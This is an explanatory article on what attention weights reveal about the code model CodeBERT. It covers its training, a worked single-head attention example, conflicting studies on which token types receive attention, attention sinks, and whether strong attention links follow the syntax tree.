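# What attention weights reveal about code language models such as CodeBERT

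## What is CodeBERT, and what does its attention compute?

CodeBERT is a neural network that converts source code into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can compare or classify. A group from the Harbin Institute of Technology, Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft released it in 2020. Their paper, *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo et al., 2020), describes it as the first large model trained jointly on natural language and several programming languages. It is a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, so it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each piece of the input draws on every other piece. Anyone can run the model and print these weights. Researchers have done so to find out what the network has learned about programs, but the weights are harder to interpret than they look.

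CodeBERT is small by 2026 standards, with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training sets). It takes in code and returns vectors instead of writing programs. Today's coding assistants are far larger and generate code, so measurements made on CodeBERT don't describe them. But CodeBERT's published parameters never change, so a measurement from 2022 still holds for the copy that people download now. The entry for Microsoft's *CodeBERT-base* in the Azure model catalogue has an update date of August 2025.

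### Design and training

Feng and colleagues took CodeBERT's architecture unchanged from RoBERTa, a model of English. The base configuration in *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. It represents each piece of the input as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer takes in one vector per piece and outputs a revised one. The heads are the units that mix information between pieces. According to the model card of Microsoft's *codebert-base*, training on code started from RoBERTa's parameters rather than random numbers.

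CodeBERT was trained on single functions, not whole programs. They came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from public GitHub repositories in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. About 2.1 million functions were paired with their documentation, and 6.4 million had none. The number of pairs ranged from 52,905 for Ruby to 662,907 for PHP, with 458,219 for Python and 500,754 for Java. Preprocessing removed functions shorter than three lines and those with "test" in their names, and cut documentation to its first paragraph. The input does not indicate which programming language a function is written in.

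Training had two objectives. For masked language modelling, the training procedure hides 15% of the pieces in a pair of documentation and code, and the network predicts each hidden piece from what remains on both sides. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{masked input}),$$

which grows when the network has given the correct piece a low probability. A separate release, Microsoft's *CodeBERT-base-mlm*, had this objective alone and makes the task easy to see. In the example that Microsoft supplies with it, the code reads "if (x is not None)", then a gap, then "(x>1)". The model gives "and" a probability of 0.60 and "or" 0.31.

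The second objective, replaced token detection, also uses the functions that have no documentation. Two n-gram models, one for English and one for code, fill the hidden positions with plausible substitutes, predicting each word from a few of its neighbours. CodeBERT then classifies every position in the input as original or replaced. If an n-gram model happens to predict the right word, that word counts as original. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Neither loss is defined in terms of grammar, variables or what a program does when it runs, so whatever CodeBERT learns about these, it learns because they help it predict hidden words and detect replaced ones.

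### Uses, and the complaint of opacity

Feng and colleagues mainly tested CodeBERT on code search, in which a programmer types a description and the model ranks functions by how well they fit it. Each test query had one right function and 999 wrong ones. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages over all queries. CodeBERT scored 0.760 across the six languages, against 0.697 for RoBERTa after the same fine-tuning (further training on the task) and 0.563 for the best of the older systems. They also attached a second network that produces text, so that the model could write documentation. The gain there was smaller, 17.83 against 16.57 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the human-written description.

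Other groups have applied CodeBERT to further tasks. *PTM4Tag+* (2024), a study of automatic tagging for questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, cites program repair as one example. Clone detection, the search for fragments of code that do the same job, is a related task, though Microsoft's repository lists it under GraphCodeBERT, a successor that also receives information about how values flow between variables. *PTM4Tag+* also warns of a namesake released by the company Hugging Face. That model was trained on the same data but has only six layers and 84 million parameters, so attention measurements from one model do not apply to the other.

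None of these scores explains how the model gets its answers. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, write that it is "not clear why these models work", and Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, refer to a "black box nature". None of the model's 125 million parameters has a label, and none of the 768 numbers in an output vector stands on its own for "this is a variable" or "this closes the loop".

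In an early experiment, Feng and colleagues hid the word "max" or "min" in 2,615 functions, left the documentation in place, and had models choose between the two words. The masked-prediction version of CodeBERT was right 85.7% of the time, and RoBERTa 62.5%. When the team also removed all the code after the gap, CodeBERT's accuracy fell to 59.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The code after the gap therefore matters a great deal, but this experiment tests the model only from the outside, so it doesn't show which part of that code matters.

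Attention weights look like a way to find out, because they link particular pieces to one another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, mentions more interpretable models as a possible side benefit.

### What goes into the model

CodeBERT receives code as subwords, which can be smaller than the tokens a programmer sees, such as keywords, names, brackets and operators. Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into subwords from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It uses byte-pair encoding, which chooses the vocabulary based on statistics from a body of text. The smallest units are single bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any input. Common words usually stay whole, while a long or rare identifier (a name the programmer chose) can become several subwords. Feng and colleagues, and later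 Saad and Sharma, name a different scheme, WordPiece, but the released model loads RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer.

In an example from Microsoft's repository, the description is "return maximum value" and the code is `def max(a,b): if a>b: return a else return b`. The tokenizer splits the description into 3 tokens and the code into 17. It also adds three special tokens: a start marker before the description, an end marker after it, and another end marker after the code. The network returns a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 23 tokens. Feng and colleagues use the final vector at the start marker to represent the whole input in code search.

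One of the 17 pieces is `):`, which a programmer would read as two tokens, a closing bracket and a colon. The tokenizer can therefore merge code tokens as well as split them, and anyone who reports attention between code tokens has to account for both. Saad and Sharma average over the subwords of each token. This works for a name that the tokenizer has split, but it cannot separate a bracket from a colon when the model has only one vector for both.

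### One attention head, step by step

The example below shows what a single head computes for the token "return" in the line `if x: return y`, taken from inside a function. The numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, the example includes only the start token, "if" and "x". A real head would also include the colon, "y", the end marker and "return" itself.

Each position has a vector of 768 numbers. In the first layer, this vector encodes the subword and its place in the sequence. The network has to add position separately because the attention formula does not account for order. The head multiplies the vector by three matrices, fixed by training, to get three vectors of 64 numbers each (768 divided among the 12 heads). Vaswani and colleagues named these vectors the query, the key and the value.

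To compute attention from "return", the head takes the dot product of the query of "return" with the key of each attended position. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A large dot product means that the query and key point in similar directions. Suppose the three dot products are 16, 0.4 and 6. The head divides each by the square root of the key's width, here √64 = 8, and gets scaled scores of 2.0, 0.05 and 0.75.

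A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

| Attended position | Dot product | Scaled score | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 16 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.70 |
| "if" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| "x" | 6 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 10.56 | 1.00 |

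Without the division by 8, softmax on the raw values 16, 0.4 and 6 would give the start token a weight above 0.9999 and leave almost nothing for the others. Vaswani and colleagues explain why scaling is needed in general. If the entries of the query and key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the width, so wide vectors produce large scores. When scores are large, softmax hardly responds to small changes, which slows training. Dividing by the square root of the width brings the variance back to 1.

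The last step uses the value vectors. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the results. With values of only two numbers each, say (1, 0) for the start token, (0, 1) for "if" and (1, 1) for "x", the output for "return" is

$$0.70\,(1, 0) + 0.10\,(0, 1) + 0.20\,(1, 1) = (0.9,\ 0.3).$$

The head does this for all positions at once. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and with $d_k$ for the width of the keys, the whole computation fits on one line:

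$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The softmax part is the table of attention weights, with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position it receives information from. For Microsoft's example, a single line of Python split into 23 pieces, each head produces 23 × 23 = 529 weights, and the 144 heads together produce 76,176. Because there are so many weights, most studies average them or count only the large ones.

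The head computes these weights afresh for every input, so they are not parameters. They have a direction, so the weight from "return" to "x" can differ from the weight from "x" to "return". The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1, so a head must distribute its attention even when no token in the input is useful. How much a token adds to the output depends on both its weight and the size of the vector that the weight multiplies.

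The layer then joins the outputs of the 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by another matrix. It adds the result to the layer's input vector and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "x" already contains information from other tokens. Saying that "return" attends to "x" in layer 9 therefore means that it draws on whatever the vector at that position contains by then.

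### The syntax tree

Attention weights link pairs of tokens, so a researcher who wants to check them needs an independent account of which pairs belong together. For code there is an obvious one. Before a computer runs a program, a parser works out its grammatical structure and records it as a tree, known as the syntax tree or abstract syntax tree (AST). For `if x: return y` the tree looks like this:

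```
if statement
    if
    x
    :
    block
        return statement
            return
            y
```

The tokens of the program sit at the ends of the branches, and the other entries are grammatical categories. "if", "x" and the colon have the same parent, the if statement, which makes them sibling tokens. "return" and "y" are siblings too, under the return statement. "return" and "x" are not, although only a colon separates them in the text. In the worked example, then, the weight of 0.20 from "return" to "x" runs from one branch of the tree to another. Wan and colleagues call a parent together with its children a "motif structure" and build their analysis on it. (A textbook abstract syntax tree drops much of the punctuation and many keywords. The trees in this line of research keep words such as "for" and "in" as tokens of their own.)

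CodeBERT never receives this tree, only a flat sequence. When Feng and colleagues tested it on summarizing code in C#, a language absent from its training data, it reached a BLEU score of 22.36, while an older system, code2seq, reached 23.04. They suspected the main reason was that code2seq uses paths through the syntax tree. But when they trained a version of CodeBERT on code laid out in the order of the tree, its generated text did not improve. The flat input makes attention weights easier to interpret. If strong weights follow the tree, CodeBERT must have learned the pattern in training, because the tree was not part of its input.

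### The naturalness of software

Most methods for reading attention come from work on English. The usual justification for carrying them over to code goes back to Abram Hindle and colleagues, who argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) that the code people actually write is repetitive and predictable, much as ordinary language is. A programming language permits endless strange programs, but programmers mostly write familiar ones. Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *CODEBERT-NT*, explain how researchers usually measure this. An n-gram model estimates the probability of each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, and the measure, cross-entropy, is in its usual form the average surprise over the m tokens of a sequence:

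$$H = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(t_i \mid t_{i-n+1}, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

With base-2 logarithms, a token with a probability of one half adds 1 to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10. Code with low cross-entropy is called natural. The measure is useful in practice because earlier studies found that lines with bugs are, on average, less natural than clean ones.

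CodeBERT-nt, a tool by Khanfir and colleagues, replaces the n-gram model with CodeBERT. It hides one element of a line at a time, skipping keywords such as "if" and "import", and takes CodeBERT's top prediction for the gap. It then records whether the prediction was exactly right, the model's confidence, and how similar the vectors of the predicted and original code are. To test these measures, the team ranked the lines of 2,510 buggy versions of 40 Java projects, counting a line as buggy if the later repair changed it. They dropped 257 of these versions after excluding imports, declarations and other lines without program logic. The ranking beat both a random order and one that put the lines with the most tokens first, and it did slightly better than n-gram models. The team acknowledges that the comparison with n-gram models is not quite even, because those models had trained on the project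 under test, while CodeBERT had trained on a much larger body of code from elsewhere.

CodeBERT-nt treats naturalness as a property of code and infers it from how well a model predicts the code, not from attention weights. Despite its title, Saad and Sharma's *Naturalness of Attention* does not give attention a naturalness score. It cites Hindle and colleagues only to argue that, because software resembles natural language in its predictability, techniques that work for analysing models of English may also help explain models of code.

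This argument is rather loose, because two kinds of text can be equally predictable while the networks that predict them work quite differently inside. A better reason to apply the borrowed methods to CodeBERT is that it has the same architecture as RoBERTa, an English model, and started from RoBERTa's parameters. This starting point also improved performance. With masked prediction as the only objective, Feng and colleagues got a code-search score of 0.755 when they started from RoBERTa and 0.700 when they started from scratch.

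A parser can automatically produce the syntax tree of any valid program, so researchers can compare attention with grammatical structure across thousands of functions without labelling any by hand. This makes code easier to study than English in one respect, because English sentences are often ambiguous and reliable syntax trees for them require trained annotators.

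## Which parts of a program receive the most attention?

Comparing attention weights with token types is simpler than comparing them with the syntax tree, because it requires only a label for each token. Researchers sort the tokens of many functions into types, such as identifiers and keywords, and measure how much attention each type receives. Two groups did this for code and published opposite results. One found that identifiers received most of the attention and that the special tokens at the start and end of the input received very little, while the other found that the special tokens received the most. The groups studied different models, but they also counted attention differently, which can reverse the ranking by itself.

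### Identifiers lead in a BERT trained on Java

In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), Rishab Sharma and Fard, with Fuxiang Chen and David Lo, compared attention on code with attention on English. (Tushar Sharma, who wrote *Naturalness of Attention* with Saad, is a different researcher.) For English they relied on *What Does BERT Look At?* by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), which studied BERT, the model from which RoBERTa descends. CodeBERT has different training objectives from BERT, so for a direct comparison the team trained a new BERT from scratch on 164,923 Java records from CodeSearchNet, with all comments removed. The model was trained to predict hidden pieces of code and to classify whether one line follows another. The second task replaces BERT's original task of classifying whether one sentence follows another. On held-out code, the model got 87.44%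 of the hidden pieces and 94.75% of the line pairs right.

The team then ran test functions through the model and used a Java parser to label each token. Identifiers received between 30% and 45% of the attention in each of the first 11 layers. Separators (brackets, commas, semicolons) ranked second in those layers and first in layer 12. Data types such as "int" received the least attention, slightly less than operators, access modifiers such as "public" and other keywords. The start and end tokens had attention scores between 0 and 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in English BERT.

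Sharma and Fard point out that identifiers and separators are also the most frequent tokens in Java. In the line `reader = new FileReader(file);` three of the eight tokens are identifiers and three are separators. A head that spread its attention evenly over this line would give identifiers 38%, which is within the 30 to 45% that the team measured. That range would show a preference for identifiers only if it exceeded their share of the tokens, and the paper doesn't report that share.

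A function usually declares a variable's type once and then uses the variable several times, so data types could also score low as a group even if each one drew a lot of attention. Their low score is therefore not clear support for Sharma and Fard's interpretation that BERT fails to connect a variable with its type.

Another experiment in the paper makes it hard to treat these attention scores as a measure of what the model has learned. The team hid all tokens of one type at a time and checked whether the model filled the gaps with tokens of the right type. They scored this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. Identifiers reached 0.93 and separators 0.98, while keywords reached 0.79 and data types 0.78. Sharma and Fard link the lower results to lower attention. However, access modifiers receive almost as little attention as data types and scored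 0.99, the highest of all. Sharma and Fard attribute this to Java having so few modifiers that they are easy to guess.

### Special tokens lead in CodeBERT

Saad and Sharma measured attention in CodeBERT itself, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions of fewer than 512 tokens each. According to the notes published with their code, they removed comments and discarded functions that their tokenizing tool could not parse, which made up less than 7.7% of the raw data. They collected the attention weights from every head and averaged them by layer and token type.

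In both languages, the special tokens had the highest average attention. The start token received the most attention in layers 2 to 4, and its share then fell until layer 7. Attention to the end token peaked in layers 5 to 7, after which attention to the start token rose again until layer 10. Attention seems to move from one special token to the other, which would make sense if the two are roughly interchangeable. Saad and Sharma note that their result agrees with the findings for English BERT and contradicts those of Sharma and Fard.

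### Totals and averages

The invented example below shows how much depends on the counting. One token in a function of 75 tokens divides its attention like this:

| Type | Number of tokens | Weight for each | Total for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| End token | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Identifiers | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Separators | 30 | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| Data types | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
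| All | 75 | | 1.00 |

Identifiers receive twice as much total attention as the start token, but the start token receives twenty times as much as the average identifier. Data types receive the least total attention, although the average data type receives twice as much as the average identifier.

Saad and Sharma report averages. Sharma and Fard's method is less clear, but their numbers make sense as the share of a token's attention that goes to all identifiers combined. They describe adding up the attention on each special token and dividing by its number of occurrences, and they say they drew the plot for identifiers in a similar way. The published numbers can't be such averages, because each token's attention weights sum to 1, and four identifiers at an average of 0.30 would already exceed that. Nor can they be the total attention each identifier receives from all the tokens in the function.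 That total averages exactly 1 over all tokens, so the leading type would have to average at least 1, but identifiers lead with less than 0.5.

Clark and colleagues also count this way. They note that the end token, which occurs twice in a typical 128-token passage, would normally get about 1/64 of the attention, so they add the two occurrences together. Sharma and Fard's repository, *Code Attention BERT*, lists Clark and colleagues' code among the sources the team adapted.

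The two results may therefore not conflict. In a function of 200 tokens, an even split would give each token a weight of 0.005. A start token with a weight of 0.05 would look negligible in Sharma and Fard's plot beside identifiers with a combined 0.40, but it would still receive ten times the average. Special tokens could well rank first in their data by average attention per token.

*Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a third measurement that fits this account, the average attention that CodeBERT gives to each word in more than 100,000 Java functions. The data type "boolean" had the highest average of all, 0.0294, and modifiers such as "public", "private" and "static" ranked highest among the keywords. These types of token ranked near the bottom in Sharma and Fard's totals. The models also differ, so the counting method may not fully explain the difference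 in rankings.

A word's average attention weight also depends on the length of the functions it appears in. The average weight is 0.1 in a function of 10 tokens and 0.005 in a function of 200, so a word that occurs mostly in short functions gets a high average even if it receives no more attention than the tokens around it. "boolean" may be such a word, because many Java methods that return a boolean only check a single condition. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't correct for length. It also can't separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, and "public" and "private" nearly always come at the beginning of a function.

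### Names that the tokenizer splits

Merging subwords also affects the count. Clark and colleagues calculate the attention to a split word by adding the weights of its pieces, because each piece makes its own contribution to the head's output. They calculate the attention from a split word by averaging over its pieces, because each piece has a full row of weights that sums to 1. After both steps, every row still sums to 1.

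Saad and Sharma write that they follow this procedure, but they describe only averaging. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name `maxRetryCount` into three subwords, and the attention weights from `return` to them are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Adding the weights gives the name 0.06, while averaging them gives it 0.02. Averaging leaves out the other 0.04, so the row no longer sums to 1. The tokenizer never splits the special tokens and rarely splits common keywords, so averaging mainly lowers the figures for identifiers, especially long ones.

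This probably doesn't produce Saad and Sharma's ranking by itself, though it does widen the gap. It divides the measured attention to a name in three pieces by three, but the start token in the table above leads by a factor of twenty. Sharma and Fard write that they "combined" the subwords but don't say how. They got similar results when they repeated their analysis on functions in which no token needed splitting, so merging is unlikely to explain what they found.

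### Why special tokens attract attention

Special tokens contain no code, so a high weight on them needs an explanation. Clark and colleagues looked for one in English BERT, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the end tokens. Each end token gave more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other end token. This counts against one explanation they considered, that end tokens gather information about the whole passage for other tokens to read, because they would then need to attend broadly to the passage.

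They suggest instead that attention to the end token works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. A head's attention weights for each token must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when the head's function doesn't apply to that token. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. For words that are not nouns, it mostly attends to the end token.

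Clark and colleagues then tested the idea with gradients, which measure how much BERT's training loss changes when an attention weight changes slightly. Attention to the end token becomes high in layer 5, and the gradients for it are very small from that layer on. Shifting a little attention to or from the end token therefore hardly changes BERT's predictions. The test covers only small changes, so it doesn't establish that BERT would do equally well without the end token. Saad and Sharma interpret the special tokens in CodeBERT the same way, partly because these tokens add little to the output despite their high attention weights.

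Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them and reports sinks in BERT, RoBERTa, large language models and image models. It defines a sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but carries little information. To meet the attention criterion, the total attention a token receives must exceed some large multiple of the mean. One study cited in the review sets the multiple at 1,000. CodeBERT would need a lower one, because in an input of 512 tokens the mean is 1 and no token can receive more than 512.

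Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some of their explanations can't apply to CodeBERT. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the sink on the first token to causal masking, the rule in text-generating models that each token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself. CodeBERT has no such rule, so its start token can attend to the whole function. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2, an early text generator, to three interacting components, and tests this on English, mathematics and code. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each component is absent from some other models that still have sinks, so the paper concludes that no single mechanism causes all sinks.

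More recently, researchers have also questioned whether sinks are idle. One explanation in the survey by Su and colleagues is that a sink adds nearly the same vector to every position, which supplies a constant that the attention formula otherwise lacks. When researchers trained GPT-2 with such a constant built in, the sink disappeared. Another explanation is that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens, which would otherwise become too similar in the deeper layers. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, cites an analysis that argues that the sink encodes global information and influences the output. If that held for CodeBERT, the no-op reading would be too simple. However, the evidence comes from quite different models, and Clark and colleagues' gradient test remains the most direct check on a close relative of CodeBERT.

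Research on attention sinks may also explain why special tokens scored far lower in Sharma and Fard's Java BERT than in English BERT. The counting method doesn't seem to explain the gap, because they appear to have counted both models in the same way. Su and colleagues report that sinks emerge in large language models only after sufficient training on enough data. English BERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens and the Java model on fewer than 165,000 functions, which may have been too few for sinks to form. CodeBERT started from RoBERTa's parameters and could have inherited its sinks. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by training the Java model on much more code and checking whether attention to the special tokens rises.

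### Identifier vectors in clone detection

Programmers who use CodeBERT to classify code usually take the vector at the start token to represent the whole function. Sharma and Fard saw in their plots that the start token received little attention and identifiers received a lot, so they proposed using the vectors at the identifiers instead.

The reasoning has a gap, because the information a token's vector collects from the function depends on the attention the token gives, not the attention it receives. A start token that received no attention from the other tokens could still hold a good summary of the function.

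The proposal worked all the same. The task was clone detection, with 901,028 records for training and 415,416 for testing. Sharma and Fard kept the parameters of their Java BERT frozen and trained only a small linear classifier on its vectors, then repeated the experiment with CodeBERT. In place of the start token's vector they used a sum of all identifier vectors, each weighted by its attention. CodeBERT's F1 rose from 0.629 to 0.762, and that of the version trained only on masked prediction from 0.634 to 0.792. (For the masked-prediction version, these scores match the precision and recall that the paper reports. For CodeBERT itself, the paper's own formula gives about 0.69 and 0.79, a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.13.)

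The change replaced one vector with a combination of many, so the gain may have little to do with attention. Pooling vectors from across a function gives the classifier more information, whichever tokens they come from. The Java BERT results suggest this. F1 was already 0.848 with identifier vectors from the first layer, compared with 0.872 with those from the twelfth. After one layer, an identifier's vector has been combined with context only once, so the classifier probably had little more than a weighted list of names, which can be enough to detect clones if they tend to share names.

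CodeBERT's start token is also a weak baseline when the parameters are frozen, because both of the model's training objectives concern individual positions and neither requires the start token to summarise a function. The Java BERT's start token was trained on a task that involves the whole input, predicting whether one line follows another. For that model, the best identifier result was only 4% better than the start token's.

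Sharma and Fard do not report two runs that would separate these explanations. A plain average over all tokens would show how much of the gain comes from pooling, and a plain average over identifiers would show whether the attention weights add anything.

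## Do strong attention links follow the syntax tree?

Two studies from 2022 seem to give opposite answers, but both can be correct because they measure different things. Wan and colleagues started from the strong attention links and counted how many are grammatical. They found that in CodeBERT's best attention head, 67% of the strong links join sibling tokens (those with the same parent in the syntax tree), and concluded that attention "aligns strongly" with the tree. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues) started from the grammatical relations and counted how many the attention weights find. It found that CodeBERT's heads pick out these relations less accurately than simple rules such as "choose the second token to the right".

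### The agreement score

Wan and colleagues score one head at a time. They run a set of functions through the model and keep only the attention weights above 0.3, which are the head's strong links. The agreement score is the share of these links that join sibling tokens:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > 0.3]\; f(i,j)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > 0.3]}$$

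Here $c$ runs over the functions, and $\alpha_{ij}(c)$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The bracketed condition counts as 1 when true and 0 otherwise, and $f(i,j)$ is 1 when the two tokens are siblings. The threshold comes from *BERTology Meets Biology* (2021), in which Jesse Vig and colleagues compared attention in protein models with protein structure.

In the line `if x: return y`, "if", "x" and the colon are siblings, and so are "return" and "y". A head might have four strong links here: from "if" to the colon, from the colon back to "if", from "return" to "y", and from "y" to "x". The first three join siblings and the last doesn't, so the head scores 75%.

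The team scored CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on Python, Java and PHP, using 5,000 random functions from the CodeSearchNet training set, cut to 512 tokens. They left out attention to the special tokens, partly because Clark and colleagues had interpreted attention to the end token as a no-op. They also left out any head with fewer than 100 strong links.

CodeBERT's highest score was 67.25% (layer 11, head 1), and GraphCodeBERT's was 59% (layer 12, head 9). The highest-scoring heads were in the deeper layers, which Wan and colleagues attribute to those layers' greater ability to capture links between distant tokens. They don't report how far apart the linked tokens are, so this explanation remains a guess.

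The paper gives no baseline for these percentages. If 120 of the 9,900 ordered pairs in a 100-token function are siblings, random links would score about 1%, far below 67%. But a head can easily beat 1% without any information about the tree. Siblings are often close together in the text, so a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens will link many of them.

Choosing the best of 144 heads also inflates the maximum. If each head had only 100 strong links and a true rate of 50%, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, and the best head would score about 63% by chance. Most heads probably have far more than 100 strong links in 5,000 functions, so the effect should be smaller. A later study with a new sample also found almost the same maximum.

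### Heads that follow position

Some heads attend to a fixed position, such as the next token, regardless of the code. In `if x: return y`, a next-token head would link "if" to "x", "x" to the colon, the colon to "return", and "return" to "y". Three of these four links join siblings, so this head would also score 75%, even though it uses no information about grammar.

To detect such heads, Wan and colleagues measure how much a head's attention varies from one function to another. They take the average weight between each pair of positions over all functions, $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$, and add up the differences from it:

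$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij}(c) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(c)}$$

If a head puts all of the third token's attention on the second token in two functions, every weight equals its average and the variability is 0. If it puts all of that attention on the first token in one function and on the second token in the other, both average weights are 0.5. The four differences from these averages add up to 2, and dividing by twice the total weight, 4, gives a variability of 0.5. With more functions, the value rises towards 1 if the attention goes to a different position in each. A higher value therefore suggests that the head follows content rather than position.

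Head 3 in layer 2 of CodeBERT mostly attends to the next token. Head 11 in layer 5 spreads its attention almost evenly and has a variability of 0.25. (One sentence in the paper attributes the next-token pattern to head 11, but this conflicts with the figure's caption and the paper's description of the head as evenly dispersed.) Head 1 in layer 11 has the highest agreement score, and its attention depends on content, which is good evidence that the score doesn't come from attending at a fixed distance.

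The measure uses only the first ten tokens of each function, to have enough data for each position. These tokens vary unusually little between functions. The header `def add(self, x, y):` is ten tokens long, and thousands of Python methods begin in almost the same way, so a head that follows content could look positional there. Wan and colleagues write that positional patterns appear consistent across the whole sequence, but they give no figures for later positions.

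The other weakness may be a misprint. In the published formula, the inner sum stops at position $i$, so it covers only each token's attention to itself and to earlier tokens. That would suit a model that generates text from left to right, but CodeBERT's tokens also attend to later ones. The formula would therefore leave out half of CodeBERT's attention table, including the whole pattern of a head that attends to the next token.

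### Were neighbouring tokens excluded?

In a footnote, Wan and colleagues write that they "exclude the condition" that two tokens are adjacent in the text. If they did, next-token attention can't explain the high scores. The footnote belongs to the definition of $f$, the function that marks siblings, and they don't say whether adjacent pairs are also excluded from the denominator, so the exclusion may apply to both parts of the score or only to $f$.

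On the literal reading, adjacent siblings no longer count as siblings, but strong links between neighbours still count as strong links. Every such link lowers the score, and a next-token head scores 0. On the other reading, the team removed adjacent pairs altogether, so a pure next-token head would have no strong links left and would drop out of the analysis.

The 67% means quite different things on the two readings. If a head has 1,000 strong links, of which 900 join neighbours and 100 join tokens further apart, and 67 of those 100 join siblings, the head scores 6.7% on the literal reading and 67% on the other. On the literal reading, the published result would mean that two thirds of the best head's strong links join siblings that are not neighbours. On the other reading, it could describe only a small share of the head's strong links.

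Saad and Sharma repeated the measurement before studying the size of the transformed vectors. They applied the same formula and threshold to their Python functions but do not mention adjacent tokens. Their highest score for attention weights alone was 67.8%, almost identical to the 67.25% that Wan and colleagues report. They assign this score to layer 10, but they also give layer 10 a score of 57%. One of the two values probably belongs to layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found their maximum.

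If the first team excluded neighbours on the literal reading and the second team didn't, the matching scores mean that adjacent siblings make almost no difference to the best head, because counting them would otherwise have raised the second team's score. This would be the strongest result for the claim that attention follows the tree. But the scores would also match if both teams' code applied the exclusion, or if neither team's did.

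The layer 2 score suggests that Saad and Sharma did count neighbours. Their best head in that layer reached 54.8%, while the best heads in layers 3, 4 and 5 reached between 34% and 39%. Layer 2 contains the next-token head that Wan and colleagues identified, and such a head scores well only if adjacent siblings count. This evidence is indirect, because the 54.8% could come from another head in the layer. The original code would settle the question, and the team wrote that they would add it to NaturalCC, their open-source toolkit for code models.

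Excluding neighbours would also leave other shortcuts available. In the call `foo(a, b, c)`, five of the six pairs of tokens exactly two places apart are siblings, because the brackets, commas and arguments have the same parent. A head that always attended two tokens ahead would score 83% on this call. However, its variability would be close to 0, so this shortcut doesn't fit head 1 in layer 11.

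A head that linked each bracket or comma to the next bracket or comma would have high variability, because those tokens occur at different places in each function. In `foo(a, b, c)`, all three of its links would join siblings, for a score of 100%. In `foo(a, bar(b), c)`, three of five would, for a score of 60%, because the other two would wrongly connect the outer call with the inner one. The head would get these scores without any information about nesting, which gives a syntax tree its structure. A head can therefore combine high agreement with high variability while following a fairly shallow pattern. Ruling this out would require scoring the head only on nested code, where the nearest delimiter is often the wrong one.

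### What a precision leaves out

The agreement score is a precision. It describes the links that a head makes and contains no information about the links it misses. Suppose a head has 10 strong links in a function, 6 of them join siblings, and the tree has 60 sibling pairs that the head could have linked. Its precision is 60%, but its recall, the share of sibling pairs it finds, is 10%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

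$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.10}{0.60 + 0.10} \approx 0.17.$$

A reader who saw only the 60% would have a much better impression of this head than one who saw the 17%.

The threshold makes low recall almost unavoidable. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so at most three of them can be above 0.3. In a function of 200 tokens, a head has 40,000 weights and at most 600 strong links, so the analysis discards at least 98.5% of the weights. The discarded share is actually higher, because many tokens give most of their attention to the special tokens.

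A long list of arguments shows the limit on recall. Ten names in brackets, separated by commas, make 21 sibling tokens and 420 ordered pairs. Even a perfect head could mark only 63 of these pairs as strong, or 15%. Low recall for a single head at this threshold is therefore partly due to this limit, and it would be unfair to blame the model for all of it.

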